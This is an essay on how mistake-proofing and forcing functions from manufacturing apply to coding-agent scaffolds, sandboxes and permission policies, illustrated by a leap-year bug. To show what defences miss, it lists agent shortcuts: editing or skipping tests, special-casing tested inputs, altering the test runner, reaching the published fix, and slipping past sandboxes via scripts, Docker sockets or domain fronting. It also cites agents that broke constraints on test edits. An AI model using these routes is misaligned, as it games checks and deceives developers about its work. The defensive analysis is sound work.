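# Mistake-proofing agent scaffolds: can shortcuts be made impossible?

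## Mistake-proofing, forcing functions and agent scaffolds

Mistake-proofing means designing a process so that a particular error cannot happen, or is obvious as soon as it does. Japanese manufacturers formalised it in the 1960s, and product designers and hospitals use it too. It has more recently been applied to AI agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them read files, run commands and make changes. That software is called the agent's *scaffold*, or sometimes its harness.

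Agents that write code sometimes take *shortcuts*, meaning they earn credit for a task without doing the work it requires. In the standard example, a developer asks an agent to fix a bug, and the agent instead edits the test that exposes it. The developer can tell the agent not to do that, or can build the scaffold so that the edit fails.

People disagree about how far a scaffold's design can replace instructions to the agent. Some think engineers should remove the option of taking shortcuts instead of depending on the agent's good behaviour. Sceptics reply that an agent searching for a passing result will find some route that nobody thought to block. Others would focus on changing what the agent tries to do. Manufacturers had a version of this argument decades earlier, about simpler machinery, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

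### Two factory devices

Shigeo Shingo, an industrial engineer at Toyota, gave mistake-proofing its Japanese name, *poka-yoke*. His book *Zero Quality Control* collects 112 shop-floor examples, most of which cost less than $100 to install.

One of the earliest examples of mistake-proofing concerns a device with two push buttons and a spring under each. Workers sometimes forgot a spring. In *A Brief Tutorial on Mistake-proofing, Poka-Yoke, and ZQC*, Grout and Downs describe a remedy in which the worker counts two springs out of the bin and puts them in a small dish before starting. If a glance at the dish after assembly shows a spring still there, the worker knows that it is missing from the product and can put it in immediately.

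Shingo offered mistake-proofing as an alternative to telling people to concentrate. Lean Blog's *Poka-Yoke and Shigeo Shingo* (2024) reproduces a passage in which he wrote that supervisors who warn workers not to forget anything are treating them "as if they possessed divine infallibility". The name reflects the same attitude. Shingo first used *baka-yoke*, "foolproofing". Around 1963 a car-body firm installed a device that stopped workers from welding seat parts on backwards, and an employee who heard the word burst into tears and asked whether she had really been such a fool. Shingo switched to *poka*, an inadvertent mistake that anyone can make, which is also the kind of error the method was meant to prevent.

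The other device comes from General Motors, whose own account Grout and Downs quote. A machine welded nuts to a sheet-metal panel, feeding them automatically underneath the panel, where the operator couldn't see them. If the feed jammed, the machine ran its cycle without welding anything, and sometimes nobody noticed until the car was assembled and a bolt had no nut to go into. The engineers drilled a hole through the electrode that holds the nut and ran an insulated wire through it, placed so that it could touch only the nut. Because the nut is metal, it closes a circuit when it is present, and the machine runs only if the circuit is closed.

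The dish shows a worker that something has gone wrong, but the worker still has to look at it and act, whereas the welder does not depend on anyone's attention. The manufacturing writer Michel Baudin (2014), in *Using Poka-Yoke Techniques for Early Defect Detection*, thinks the dish therefore does not count as mistake-proofing, because it adds a handling step and does not physically prevent the omission, and because a new operator under time pressure will probably skip it. He prefers devices such as a printer slot whose shape keeps out a cartridge of the wrong colour. Shingo used the term more broadly. Baudin (2013), in *Yet Another Post About Poka-Yoke*, quotes him as including any system that inspects every item and requires immediate action on errors or defects. So "mistake-proofing" covers both devices that make an error impossible and devices that make it easy to notice, and a claim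 about one kind does not carry over to the other.

### When to inspect, and whether to stop

Shingo distinguished errors from defects. A worker's error causes a defect in the product, but there is some time between the two to intervene. He classified inspection methods by where in that sequence they act.

*Judgment inspection* sorts bad finished items from good ones. It keeps defects away from customers but does nothing about their cause. *Informative inspection* also finds problems after the fact, but reports them so that someone can correct the process. Either the next worker down the line or the worker who did the job may do the checking. Self-checks are faster, and the dish is one example. *Source inspection* happens before the operation and checks whether the conditions for doing it properly are in place, as the welder's circuit does. Little (2017), in *Informative Inspection and Daily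 Work*, explains Shingo's diagram of the subject as a short route, where someone catches the error before any defect exists, and a long route, where the defect starts the feedback.

Mistake-proofing devices also differ in what they do when they detect a problem. The Lean Enterprise Institute's *Poka Yoke* distinguishes shutdown devices, which keep a machine from starting if a workpiece is in wrong, from warning devices, which sound a buzzer or light a lamp. *What Is Mistake-Proofing?*, the opening chapter of a book on mistake-proofing in health care, lists four responses, from most to least preferred: forced control, where physical shape or electronics stop the error from taking effect; shutdown of the process; a warning signal; and a sensory alert such as a visual cue. The preferred devices are generally those that require the least attention and leave the user the least discretion.

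A warning informs the user but leaves every action available, so the user still has discretion over whether to heed it. That discretion is important when the user is an AI agent.

### Forcing functions

The design researcher Donald Norman, in *The Design of Everyday Things*, has a name for the strong end of that scale. A *forcing function* is a constraint under which "failure at one stage prevents the next step from happening". He describes three forms that safety engineers use:

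- An **interlock** makes operations happen in the right order. Opening the door of a microwave oven cuts the power, so nobody can reach inside while it is running.
- A **lock-in** keeps an operation going until some condition holds. A word processor that will not close until the user has either saved the document or declined to save it has a mild one.
- A **lockout** keeps people away from a dangerous place or prevents an event. Stairwells in American public buildings have a gate at ground level, so that people fleeing a fire do not run on down into the basement.

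Grout and Downs apply Norman's term to the General Motors welder, which in his vocabulary is an interlock.

What separates these devices from persuasion is that they work whatever the user thinks. Lockton, in *Eight design patterns for errorproofing*, gives the case of a milling machine that will not start until its guard is in place. The operator fits the guard, and it makes no difference whether the operator has come to care about safety. A seatbelt warning light leaves the driver to decide, whereas an interlock between belt and ignition does not. For anyone who doubts that they can reliably shape an agent's goals, this indifference to attitude is most of the appeal. (It has a cost. Norman notes that people disable forcing functions they find a nuisance.)

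Norman also gives an example about batteries that is useful for software. An ordinary cylindrical battery fits into its compartment either way round, and inserting it the wrong way can damage the equipment. Designers can prevent the mistake with a shape that fits only in the correct orientation, or make it harmless with contacts that work in either orientation.

### How safety hierarchies rank the options

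Health care has turned these preferences into official rankings. The Betsy Lehman Center's *Action hierarchy tool* credits the original categories to the National Center for Patient Safety (NCPS) at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The *NCPS Patient Safety Intervention Hierarchy* lists interlocks and other forcing functions among the stronger actions, along with simplifying a process by removing steps. Checklists and software changes rank in the middle. Training, warnings, double checks and new policies rank last because they depend on memory and vigilance.

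ECRI's *Implement High-Leverage and Layered Risk-Reduction Strategies Using ISMP’s Hierarchy of Effectiveness*, a 2026 article from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, ranks risk-reduction strategies in a similar order, with forcing functions at the top. In one of its examples, a hard stop in the hospital's record system prevents practitioners from changing the intravenous route on an order for vincristine, a chemotherapy drug. Written rules, which the article describes as important but frequently violated, rank just above education and reminders. The suggestion to "be more careful" is at the bottom.

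None of this is a reason to drop the weak measures. ECRI recommends layering strategies because a single one is rarely enough. The Joint Commission's *Guidelines for Development of Strong Corrective Actions* similarly describes training and policy as often necessary to establish what people should do, but unlikely to be enough alone.

In an AI scaffold, a system prompt that forbids test-editing corresponds to the reminder and a read-only test file to the interlock, but the ranking may not carry over directly if the agent breaks the rule deliberately. *What Is Mistake-Proofing?* uses Norman's distinction between slips, where the intention is right but the execution goes wrong, and mistakes, where the intention itself is wrong. Mistake-proofing works better on slips, because the designer has to know the correct intention well before the action. Neither category covers a *violation*, which is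 a deliberate departure from a rule. A worker who forgets a spring was trying to build the switch correctly and will normally do so once the slip is blocked, whereas blocking a violation doesn't remove the aim behind it.

Some agent shortcuts look much more like violations than forgetfulness. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of how to reward coding agents, records a case in which an agent acknowledged a constraint on modifying tests and then wrote a new file into the test directory anyway. "Deliberate" may or may not be the right word for a language model's behavior, but scaffold design depends on whether a blocked agent then tends to take the honest route or try another shortcut, which factory experience with forgetful people cannot tell us.

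### The agent's loop

A language model produces text but cannot open a file or run a program, so the scaffold does both for it. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold takes the user's input and uses the model to generate either a reply or a *tool call*, a structured request to do something. It carries out any tool call and adds the result to the text that the model receives next, and the cycle repeats. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

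Suppose a repository contains a function that counts the days between two dates but ignores leap years. A test calls it with 28 February and 1 March 2024 and expects 2. The function returns 1, so the test fails. A developer asks an agent to fix the bug, and the agent can also edit the test file, which is in the same repository.

In an honest run, the model requests the source file and the scaffold returns its contents. The model then requests a test run and receives the failure message. It sends an edit that adds leap-year handling, requests another test run, sees a pass, and reports that the work is done. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* traces a similar request, in which the model does the reasoning while the harness executes commands, manages permissions and determines when the loop ends.

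Since every action passes through the scaffold, it is a natural place for a forcing function. The scaffold can block a tool call, just as the welder won't cycle. But some tools permit far more than others. A tool that runs shell commands, unlike one that only reads files, permits anything those commands can do, including writing and running a program, so a developer who approves it has approved more actions than anyone could list.

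### Why tests invite shortcuts

The *verifier* is the set of tests or scripts that decides whether the bug is fixed. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for training and evaluating coding agents. Researchers collect pairs of reported issues and their fixes from public repositories. They set the repository back to its state before the fix, give the agent the issue, and afterwards run tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. These tests are normally hidden from the agent, but in the leap-year case the agent can see them.

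Passing the tests only approximates a correct fix. *Reward hacking* means taking a shortcut that exploits the gap between how someone measures success and what they wanted, whether in training, testing or use. *Coding or Cheating?* explains that training can produce reward hacking because it reinforces whatever behaviour earns the reward, and editing the test earns the same reward as repairing the function. This can happen without malice or confusion about the task.

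In Shingo's terms, the final test run is a judgment inspection, which accepts or rejects a finished item. The test runs during the loop are self-checks, which feed results back to whoever is doing the work. Shingo liked self-checks because they are fast, and he could assume that a worker would not tamper with the gauge. The same cannot be assumed of coding agents. *Truthgate* (2026) points out that common benchmarks score an agent by running tests on the repository it leaves behind, which a cheating agent controls.

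### What "structurally impossible" means

People say that a scaffold "prevents" cheating when they may mean anything from a stern instruction to a locked file system. A stricter term helps. An outcome is *structurally impossible* if, of all the action sequences the scaffold permits, none ends in that outcome. In symbols, let P be the set of permitted sequences from a given starting point, and B the set of undesired end states. Then B is structurally impossible when

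end(s) is not in B, for every s in P.

The definition does not involve probability. An instruction not to edit tests may make the edit very rare, but the edit remains in P, whereas a permission setting that makes the edit fail changes P. The definition therefore does not depend on the agent's motives or ability, and if it holds for a weak agent, it also holds for a strong one in the same scaffold.

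A claim that strong is hard to prove. P contains everything the software permits, including through bugs, which may be more than its designer intended. It also contains sequences of actions, so checking actions one at a time is not enough. Suppose a scaffold's editing tool blocks writes to the test file, but its shell tool will run any script. The agent can use the editing tool to write a harmless-looking script in another folder, then run the script to rewrite the test file. The block doesn't prevent this because it only covers edits made to the test file with the editing tool.

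The definition is also far too easy to satisfy on its own, because a scaffold that permits no actions makes every kind of cheating impossible. A useful scaffold must also permit at least one sequence of actions, preferably a convenient one, that ends in properly fixed code.

Even the welder passes only with a qualification. If P covers what a jammed or empty feeder can do, then welding without a nut is impossible, or close to it (the General Motors account says only "we try to control the process"). But the circuit detects metal touching a wire, so another piece of metal in the right position would presumably close it too. A feeder does not try substitute pieces of metal, so the engineers could safely treat conductivity as a sign that a nut was present. If the feeder were replaced by something that tries alternatives until the machine cycles, the same device would offer much less protection.

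### Blocking the action and blocking the outcome

The obvious barrier in the leap-year case is to make the test file read-only. Even if no script could get round this, the agent could still get a successful result without editing the test file or fixing the function. It could add a line to the function that checks for 28 February and 1 March 2024 and returns 2, which would leave the function wrong for 2028. It could also configure the test runner to skip the test, make the program exit early with a success code, or return a specially built object that counts as equal to anything.

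Let W be the set of permitted action sequences that end in credit for unfixed code. Forbidding an action removes from W only the sequences that contain it, so W becomes empty only if every sequence in W contains that action. Editing the test file is the most obvious shortcut, but forbidding it doesn't empty W because an agent can get credit for unfixed code in other ways.

Researchers' lists of shortcuts support this. *The Verification Horizon* puts changing the tests or their expected outputs in one category and has separate categories for tampering with the evaluation harness, fitting code to the visible tests, and searching online for the published fix. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) describes an experiment that gave an agent a function to write and a test file it was told not to change. The researchers had an AI judge label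 the 166 code-writing steps in 42 runs that had cheated, using a list of mechanisms that included modifying the tests, special-casing the inputs, and writing code that inspects its caller to decide what to return.

Alternatively, the developer can stop test edits from earning credit. The agent may edit anything, but the developer copies only the changed source file to another machine and grades it there against a clean copy of the tests. The agent can still rewrite its own copy of the test, but this no longer affects the result, much as symmetrical contacts make a battery's orientation irrelevant. The altered test runner has no effect either, because it stays on the agent's machine. An honest agent can still add its own tests, which a read-only folder would prevent.

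Running clean tests on another machine does not catch the line that special-cases one pair of dates, because that line is in the source file and passes the clean test too. Hidden tests on other dates would catch it, but they might miss a function that treats every fourth year as a leap year, which is right for 2024 and 2028 but wrong for 2100. To make credit for unfixed code structurally impossible, the verifier would have to reject every piece of wrong code the agent could submit, and a handful of tests cannot do that. If the separation holds, clean tests on another machine can rule out only the credit that the agent gains by altering the tests.

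The choice of outcome can also leave gaps in the other direction. *Coding or Cheating?* is mainly about agents that recover the original fix from the environment, which is possible because researchers usually build these environments by cloning the full repository and resetting it to an earlier state. An agent that finds the real leap-year patch and copies it produces correct code. That may satisfy a developer who wanted working software, but a researcher who wanted to measure or train the ability to fix bugs has given credit for work the agent did not do. A barrier against "credit for unfixed code" would not have prevented this, because the code was fixed.

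## The case for removing the option, with sandboxes and allowlists

People who favour removing the option argue that an instruction leaves the decision with the model. A model whose system prompt forbids editing tests may comply, lose track of the instruction two hundred tool calls later, or give more weight to getting the tests to pass. As Winninger (2026) puts it in *Steerability via constraints*, "Prompts are advisory", whereas type checkers and network filters block whatever breaks their rules, regardless of the prompt.

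Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, surveys 39 papers and separates what someone can persuade a model to decide from what happens when that decision reaches the operating system, two questions that people tend to confuse. A well-behaved model can still do damage if nothing limits its actions, while even a hijacked model can't do damage through an action that the system refuses. Much of this literature concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a file or web page that the agent will read, rather than agents that cheat on their own initiative. The argument still applies to those agents because the system refuses an action regardless of why the agent tried it.

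Madatha (2026) goes further in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, arguing that every control on an agent should be ordinary, testable code because one unpredictable component cannot be trusted to control another. That seems too strong. Two unreliable checks that fail in different circumstances catch more together than either does alone, and the leading coding agents use a second model to review some requests. A weaker claim is easier to defend: a developer can test a path rule and know what it will do tomorrow, which is not true of an instruction in a prompt.

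### Three principles from 1975

The idea is much older than language models. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which set out eight design principles for computers that several people share. Three of them explain most of how modern agent sandboxes work.

*Least privilege* means that a program gets only the access its job requires. An agent fixing a date function needs write access to one source file but not to the tests. Madatha places his permission tiers for coding agents in this tradition.

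*Fail-safe defaults* means that the system refuses everything the designer hasn't explicitly permitted. This makes the designer's mistakes easier to notice. If the designer forgets a permission, an honest user gets refused and complains, whereas a forgotten prohibition goes unnoticed until somebody uses the gap.

*Complete mediation* means that the system checks every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because permissions might have changed since. The scaffold lacked complete mediation in the case of the agent that used a script to rewrite a test file its editing tool could not change. It checked edits made with the tool but not edits made by the script.

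### How a sandbox refuses a write

Suppose the leap-year agent tries the same trick inside a sandbox that makes the test folder read-only. It writes a short Python script in a temporary folder and asks the scaffold to run it. The script opens `tests/test_dates.py` for writing so it can change the expected answer from 2 to 1.

Before starting the script, the scaffold sets up the sandbox. On Linux, both Codex and Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) use bubblewrap, a program that gives a process its own restricted view of the file system. According to *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of the source code of eleven scaffolds, Codex mounts the entire file system read-only and mounts the writable folders on top. It also separates the process from the machine's network, users and other processes. On macOS, both products use Seatbelt, a built-in framework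 that checks a process's operations against a profile.

The script then runs. Programs can write to a disk only through a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Because the path is on a read-only mount, the kernel returns an error instead of an open file, and the test still expects 2. Python stops with that error, and the scaffold passes the message to the model as the result of its tool call.

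No step in this sequence involved reading the command's text or guessing its purpose. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that the restrictions also cover any scripts, programs or subprocesses that a command launches, so the agent gains nothing by having its script call a shell that calls another script.

However, neither product makes the tests read-only by default. Both let sandboxed commands write almost anywhere in the project folder, which normally contains the tests. A standard sandbox therefore protects the rest of the computer from the agent but does very little to protect the tests.

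### How a proxy filters the network

An agent that cannot change the test might try to download the published fix. Anthropic's documentation describes how Claude Code handles such a request. On Linux, the sandboxed command has no network connection. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks all connections except the one to a *proxy*, a program that makes network connections for other programs. The proxy runs on the same machine but outside the sandbox, and Claude Code sets environment variables that direct programs to it.

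Suppose the agent runs `curl`, a common download tool, with an address on github.com. `curl` reads the variables and sends a connection request to the proxy, which checks the hostname against a list of permitted hosts. The list starts empty. If github.com isn't on it, Claude Code may ask the user or the proxy may block the connection, depending on the settings. A program that doesn't use the variables can't connect at all, because the proxy is the only way out of the sandbox. This is why most database drivers can't connect from inside the sandbox, even to a permitted host.

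Once a hostname passes, the proxy looks up its addresses and refuses the connection if all of them are local. Without this step, a harmless-looking hostname could lead to a private service on the developer's machine.

Filtering by hostname is coarse. By default, the proxy does not decrypt traffic and relies on the hostname that the program supplies. Anthropic warns that code could use domain fronting, which hides the real destination behind a permitted name, to reach a host that isn't on the list. An agent may also be able to cheat using only permitted hosts. If the developer has permitted github.com so that the agent can fetch dependencies, the agent can also fetch the project's own fix from there. A permitted package registry might offer a later release of the project with the bug already repaired.

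Codex's cloud version runs a setup phase before the agent starts, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Setup can use the network to install dependencies, but the agent then works offline unless the developer allows network access. Secrets such as passwords are available during setup and removed before the agent starts.

Removing something from the agent's environment is more reliable than guarding it there. Anthropic recommends keeping credentials outside the environment and having a proxy add them to outgoing requests, so the agent can use a service without seeing the credentials. The same approach would suit an answer key, since an agent can't read a file that isn't on its machine.

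### Why file and network limits depend on each other

Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs to limit both file access and network access, because a gap in one can undo the other. If the agent can read private files and has an open network connection, it can send the files anywhere. If the network is closed but the agent can write to any file, it can still get online, for example, by editing the startup file that runs outside the sandbox whenever the developer opens a terminal, or the settings file that defines the sandbox.

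This is why both products protect certain files even inside folders where the agent can write. Claude Code blocks sandboxed commands from changing its own settings, shell startup files in the working folder, and Git hooks, which are scripts Git runs automatically on events such as a commit. Otherwise, the agent could write a hook that runs with full access when a developer commits the agent's work. Codex makes the whole `.git` folder read-only, along with two folders that hold agent configuration.

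Some gaps are hard to classify as either files or networking. Docker, which runs software in containers, receives requests through a socket that appears as a file. Anthropic warns that a sandboxed command with access to this socket effectively has access to the host machine, because it can use Docker to do what the sandbox forbids. A developer may add the socket's path to an allowlist intending only to let tests start a database.

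### Rules that the scaffold checks first

A sandbox limits a process while it runs. *Permission rules* apply earlier, when the scaffold checks a tool call and either runs it, refuses it or asks the user. People often call both "permissions", but the two mechanisms cover different things and fail in different ways.

In Claude Code, permission rules apply to nearly every tool, while the sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. The file-reading, file-editing and web tools run outside the sandbox, as do various helper programs. A sandbox setting that hides a file from shell commands therefore doesn't stop the file-reading tool from opening it. Neither layer alone provides what Saltzer and Schroeder call complete mediation. According to Anthropic, however, Claude Code adds the paths in its file-editing rules to the sandbox's restrictions, so a developer can write one rule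 that stops both the editing tool and a script from changing the test folder.

Rules about shell commands are weaker, because the scaffold has to judge a command by its text. Suppose a developer forbids any command that starts with `rm -r tests`, which deletes the test folder. The agent could give the full path to the `rm` program, put the folder's name in a variable, move the folder, or write three lines of Python. A shell is a programming language, so there are endless ways to write a command with the same effect. Rashidi's survey reports that researchers who tested real lists of forbidden commands found ways around most of them.

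The effect of a missed match depends on the kind of list, which illustrates Saltzer and Schroeder's point about defaults. Claude Code lets users list commands that may run outside the sandbox, and Anthropic notes that an entry for `docker` does not match a script that calls `docker` or a command that uses the program's full path. A missed match on this list is safe because the command stays in the sandbox, whereas on a list of forbidden commands it would let the command run.

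Some scaffolds catch more than simple matching does. Barbaste and colleagues describe how Hermes, from Nous Research, undoes common disguises such as split quotation marks before it compares a command with 47 dangerous patterns. OpenCode, an open-source agent, parses each command to work out which files it names. Neither method can establish in general what a script will do without running it.

Text checks work much better on files with a fixed format. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) built one for agents that choose outdated versions of software packages. It uses a *hook*, a program that the scaffold runs before a tool call and that can block the call. When the agent tries to save its list of dependencies, the hook looks up the newest release of each. If a version is out of date, it blocks the write and tells the agent which version to use.

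They tried this on 60 programming tasks, with three runs per task for each of two agents, with and without the hook. Without it, Claude Opus 5.5 declared an outdated version in 29% of valid runs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%. With the hook, the agents still proposed outdated versions about as often, but Opus ended on the latest release in 39 of the 42 runs where it had proposed an outdated one, and DeepSeek did in 52 of 54.

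Sharma and colleagues present this as an improvement on prompting, which they say can never guarantee the result. They are right about guarantees, but their experiment doesn't compare the two approaches, because neither condition instructed the agents to use the latest version. The error they study is also closer to a slip than a violation. An agent that remembers an old version number from training usually has no reason to prefer it, so it normally accepts the correction.

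In two runs, Opus still put an outdated package in a part of the file that the hook did not parse. In 11 runs, DeepSeek suspected that the hook's message was a prompt injection, partly because OpenCode returned the message as a tool error without saying where it came from. Sharma and colleagues also accept that a hook of this kind can never fully cover Python projects that build their list of dependencies by running code. Shell commands present the same difficulty.

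### Allowlists, narrow tools and tiers

An allowlist lets the agent do only what is listed, while a denylist lets it do anything except what is listed. A developer can often use either one for the same purpose, but if the developer forgets to list an action, an allowlist blocks it and a denylist permits it.

Two file policies could stop the agent from editing the test in the leap-year project. The first makes everything writable except `tests/`, and the second makes everything read-only except `src/`, where the date function is. But pytest, a Python test runner, automatically loads any file called `conftest.py` in the project's main folder, and code in that file can make it skip a test. The first policy lets the agent create this file, but the second blocks it even if the developer has never heard of `conftest.py`. The second policy will also block some honest work, such as a fix that requires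 changing a configuration file, but the agent then gets an error that the developer can see.

The same choice applies to tools. A scaffold can give the model a general shell or *typed tools*, each of which does one job and takes named inputs that the scaffold can check. Barbaste and colleagues found designs ranging from mini-SWE-agent, a research scaffold whose only tool is a shell, to Claude Code, which has 43 typed tools. In OpenCode, denying a tool completely also removes it from the list the model sees.

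The number of tools an agent has is a poor measure of how much it can do. Claude Code has a mode in which a lead agent directs several workers, and Barbaste and colleagues report that each worker has an allowlist of 16 tools. Two of those tools are shells, so the list restricts the workers much less than its length suggests.

Even two narrow tools can together let an agent run any program. A scaffold might have no shell, only one tool that edits files in `src/` and another that takes no inputs and runs the tests. The agent can write any program into the date module and then run the tests, which import the module and execute the program. Any agent that can write code and have it run needs an operating-system sandbox around the running code, however narrow its tools are.

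Developers usually group these choices into a few tiers. OpenAI's Codex documentation describes three common modes. In read-only mode, the agent can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In workspace-write mode, it can edit the project and run routine commands there. The third mode, `danger-full-access`, removes the restrictions. A read-only agent could explain the leap-year bug but not fix it without approval, a workspace-write agent could fix it, and a full-access agent could do anything the developer can. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows only the first two modes and requires approval for unfamiliar internet domains.

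Few projects seem to write such limits down. Madatha found that fewer than 1% of agent configuration files in public repositories declared permission boundaries, compared with 33% of the workflow files that automate builds in GitHub Actions. He calls this result only indicative, since it depends on a fragile parser and 31 confirmed cases. Developers may also set permissions elsewhere.

### Claude Code and Codex in late 2026

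Both products use the same operating-system mechanisms on Linux and macOS, but their defaults differ. The table describes Codex as it runs on a developer's own machine. Its sources are Anthropic's documentation as of October 2026; OpenAI's documentation from the summer, including *Permissions*; and *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026), a developer's account of changes up to August.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
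|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at first launch | Off until the user enables it | On |
| Default write access | Project and temporary folders, minus protected paths | Project and temporary folders, minus protected paths |
| Default read access | Nearly the whole computer | Nearly the whole computer |
| Default network access for commands | No hosts permitted at first; new ones need approval | Off |
| If the sandbox cannot start or enforce the policy | Runs commands without it, unless the user changes a setting | Refuses to run the command |
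| Native Windows | No sandbox | Sandbox available, with a weaker fallback |

Codex follows the 1975 principles more closely by default. A Claude Code user can get similar protection by turning on the sandbox and changing the setting that lets commands run without it when the sandbox can't start. Even Codex hasn't always failed safely. Vaughan reports that until version 0.150.0, its Linux and Windows sandboxes silently allowed access to paths they could not evaluate. They now refuse it.

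Vaughan also reports that Codex retired its `untrusted` policy in August. That policy prompted the user before every command that changed something, even inside the sandbox, while its replacement prompts only when the agent tries to go beyond the sandbox. The developer's choice of boundary now matters more, because nobody reviews what happens inside it unless the developer adds rules for particular commands. Anthropic offers a similar mode, partly because people who approve requests all day stop reading them.

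Some sandboxes also let commands run outside them. When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the model can ask to run it again outside. Depending on the mode, a person decides, a second model decides, or the command runs without review. If a developer has approved all `pytest` commands to avoid repeated prompts, that rule also approves a retry outside the sandbox, where the tests would execute the agent's code with the developer's full access. One setting disables these retries. Codex sends requests to leave the sandbox to the user, or to a reviewing agent if the developer chooses. Barbaste and colleagues found that the action is refused if the reviewing agent times out or returns a malformed answer.

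So in their ordinary interactive settings, neither product quite matches the claim that a refused operation doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. The model doing the work can't override the refusal, but a tired user or a second model may still let the command run outside the sandbox. The claim fits the stricter settings, which don't allow commands to run outside it.

Four of the eleven scaffolds that Barbaste and colleagues studied, including OpenCode and Aider, have no operating-system isolation. Pi, a deliberately minimal scaffold, leaves isolation to optional extensions because, according to its documentation, a partial sandbox inside the program "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". This objection is serious, since someone could easily read "sandbox enabled" as "tests protected", but it is much weaker when the developer has written down and tested the sandbox's limits.

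### A policy for the leap-year bug

Here is a small policy, in Codex's configuration format, for the running example. It assumes the date function is in `src/`, the test is in `tests/`, and the developer has already installed the dependencies.

```toml
approval_policy = "never"
web_search = "disabled"
default_permissions = "bugfix"

[permissions.bugfix.filesystem]
":minimal" = "read"
":tmpdir" = "write"

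[permissions.bugfix.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"." = "read"
"src" = "write"
".git" = "deny"

[permissions.bugfix.network]
enabled = false
```

The first line turns off approval prompts, so the agent cannot ask a person for more access partway through. The second line is necessary because the network setting for commands does not control web search, which is a separate tool. `:minimal` covers the system files that common programs need. The agent can read the project and write in `src/` and a temporary folder, but it has no access to `.git`, where the project's history might contain the fix.

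If the sandbox works as documented and every other tool obeys the same limits, the policy guarantees a few things:

- No command can alter the original test, change the test runner's configuration in the main folder, or add a `conftest.py` there.
- No command can download the published fix or recover it from the local Git history.
- No command can change files elsewhere on the computer, apart from temporary ones.

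These hold for any script in any language, and the developer did not have to predict which script the agent would write. In the earlier notation, the policy removes from P every sequence of commands that ends with a changed test file on disk. But W, the set of sequences that end in credit for unfixed code, still has members:

- Special-casing the tested dates and exiting early with a success code both still work, because they need only an edit in `src/`.
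- Code in `src/` runs in the same process as the test, so it can alter the test runner in memory. A read-only setting protects the file on disk and has no effect on the copy that Python has already loaded.
- The agent can copy the tests to the temporary folder, weaken the copy, run it and report a pass. This only works on a developer who accepts the report without running the original tests.

If the project is public, the model may have seen the fix during training and can reproduce it from memory, which no file or network rule can block.

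The guarantees also depend on whoever wrote the policy. Rashidi notes that every enforcement mechanism in his survey relies on an honest policy author and doesn't address mistakes in the policy. A mistake would be easy to make here because many projects keep each test next to the code it tests. There, the line that makes `src` writable would let the agent edit the tests too, without any warning. Codex offers a partial safeguard for rules about commands. The author can include examples that should and should not match, and Codex checks them when it loads the rule. For file rules, the developer can use Codex's `sandbox` command to try overwriting a test under the agent's restrictions before running the agent.

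## Protected tests, separate grading and staged commits

The leap-year policy kept commands away from the test file, but an agent under it could still get credit for a broken function. File permissions protect files, but the developer also needs to protect the live system that receives the change and the verdict that the bug is fixed. How well the verdict is protected depends on where the tests are and where they run. A developer can choose among four levels of protection: writable tests, read-only tests, hidden tests, and grading in a separate environment.

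### Writable and read-only tests

At the loosest level, the agent can edit the tests, as it can by default in Codex and Claude Code. It can take any shortcut, including changing the expected 2 to a 1. It also gets full feedback, because it can run the test, read the failure, and add a line that prints intermediate values. If the test is wrong, the agent can correct it.

A read-only lock stops an agent from tampering with tests, provided it also covers the test runner's configuration. The drawbacks are small. The agent still sees every test failure, but it can't repair a faulty test or update one after renaming a function, so it has to report the problem and wait. The developer can still give it a separate folder for its own tests.

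*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much such a lock would prevent. The researchers traced 419 episodes of reward hacking in benchmark runs and checked which ones each protection would have made impossible by itself. Read-only task files would have closed the route in about a third of the tasks where agents had gained control of something that belonged to the grader. The remaining routes included altered software packages, changes to how programs import code, writes through a running service, and tampering inside the submitted work. The true share prevented is probably lower than a third, because the researchers looked back at finished runs and counted a closed route as a success even if the agent would have tried another.

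The lock also permits the line that special-cases the tested dates:

```python
def days_between(start, end):
    if (start, end) == (date(2024, 2, 28), date(2024, 3, 1)):
        return 2
    ...  # the old, broken calculation
```

A test of this kind is a list of inputs and the answers they should give. Let T be the set of tested inputs, a(x) the right answer for input x, and f the function under test. The test passes when

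f(x) = a(x), for every x in T.

The lock stops an agent from changing the test inputs and expected answers. But an agent that can read the answers can still write code that returns them for those inputs, whatever the code does on other inputs. The leap-year test checks only one input, so a single `if` is enough to pass it.

The same trick works on much larger tasks. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long coding jobs in real repositories. The agent has to extend a small scripting language so that `"abcdef"[::2]`, which takes every second letter, returns "ace". An agent that finds "ace" in the tests can hard-code it instead of implementing the feature.

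### Hidden tests

If the tests are hidden, the agent can't copy answers from them. The developer keeps `test_dates.py` outside the project and adds it after the agent has stopped. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of whether coding agents can act like staff engineers, hides its marking rubric in the same way and gives the agent no repository history from after the starting point.

The agent can still submit a wrong function, and the tests may miss the error. Suppose the developer draws n date pairs at random and the function is wrong on a fraction p of the possible pairs. It then passes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1%, that is about 37% for 100 pairs and under 1% for 500. But if the developer draws only dates between 1950 and 2050, the function that treats every fourth year as a leap year is right on every pair, so it passes however many pairs the developer draws.

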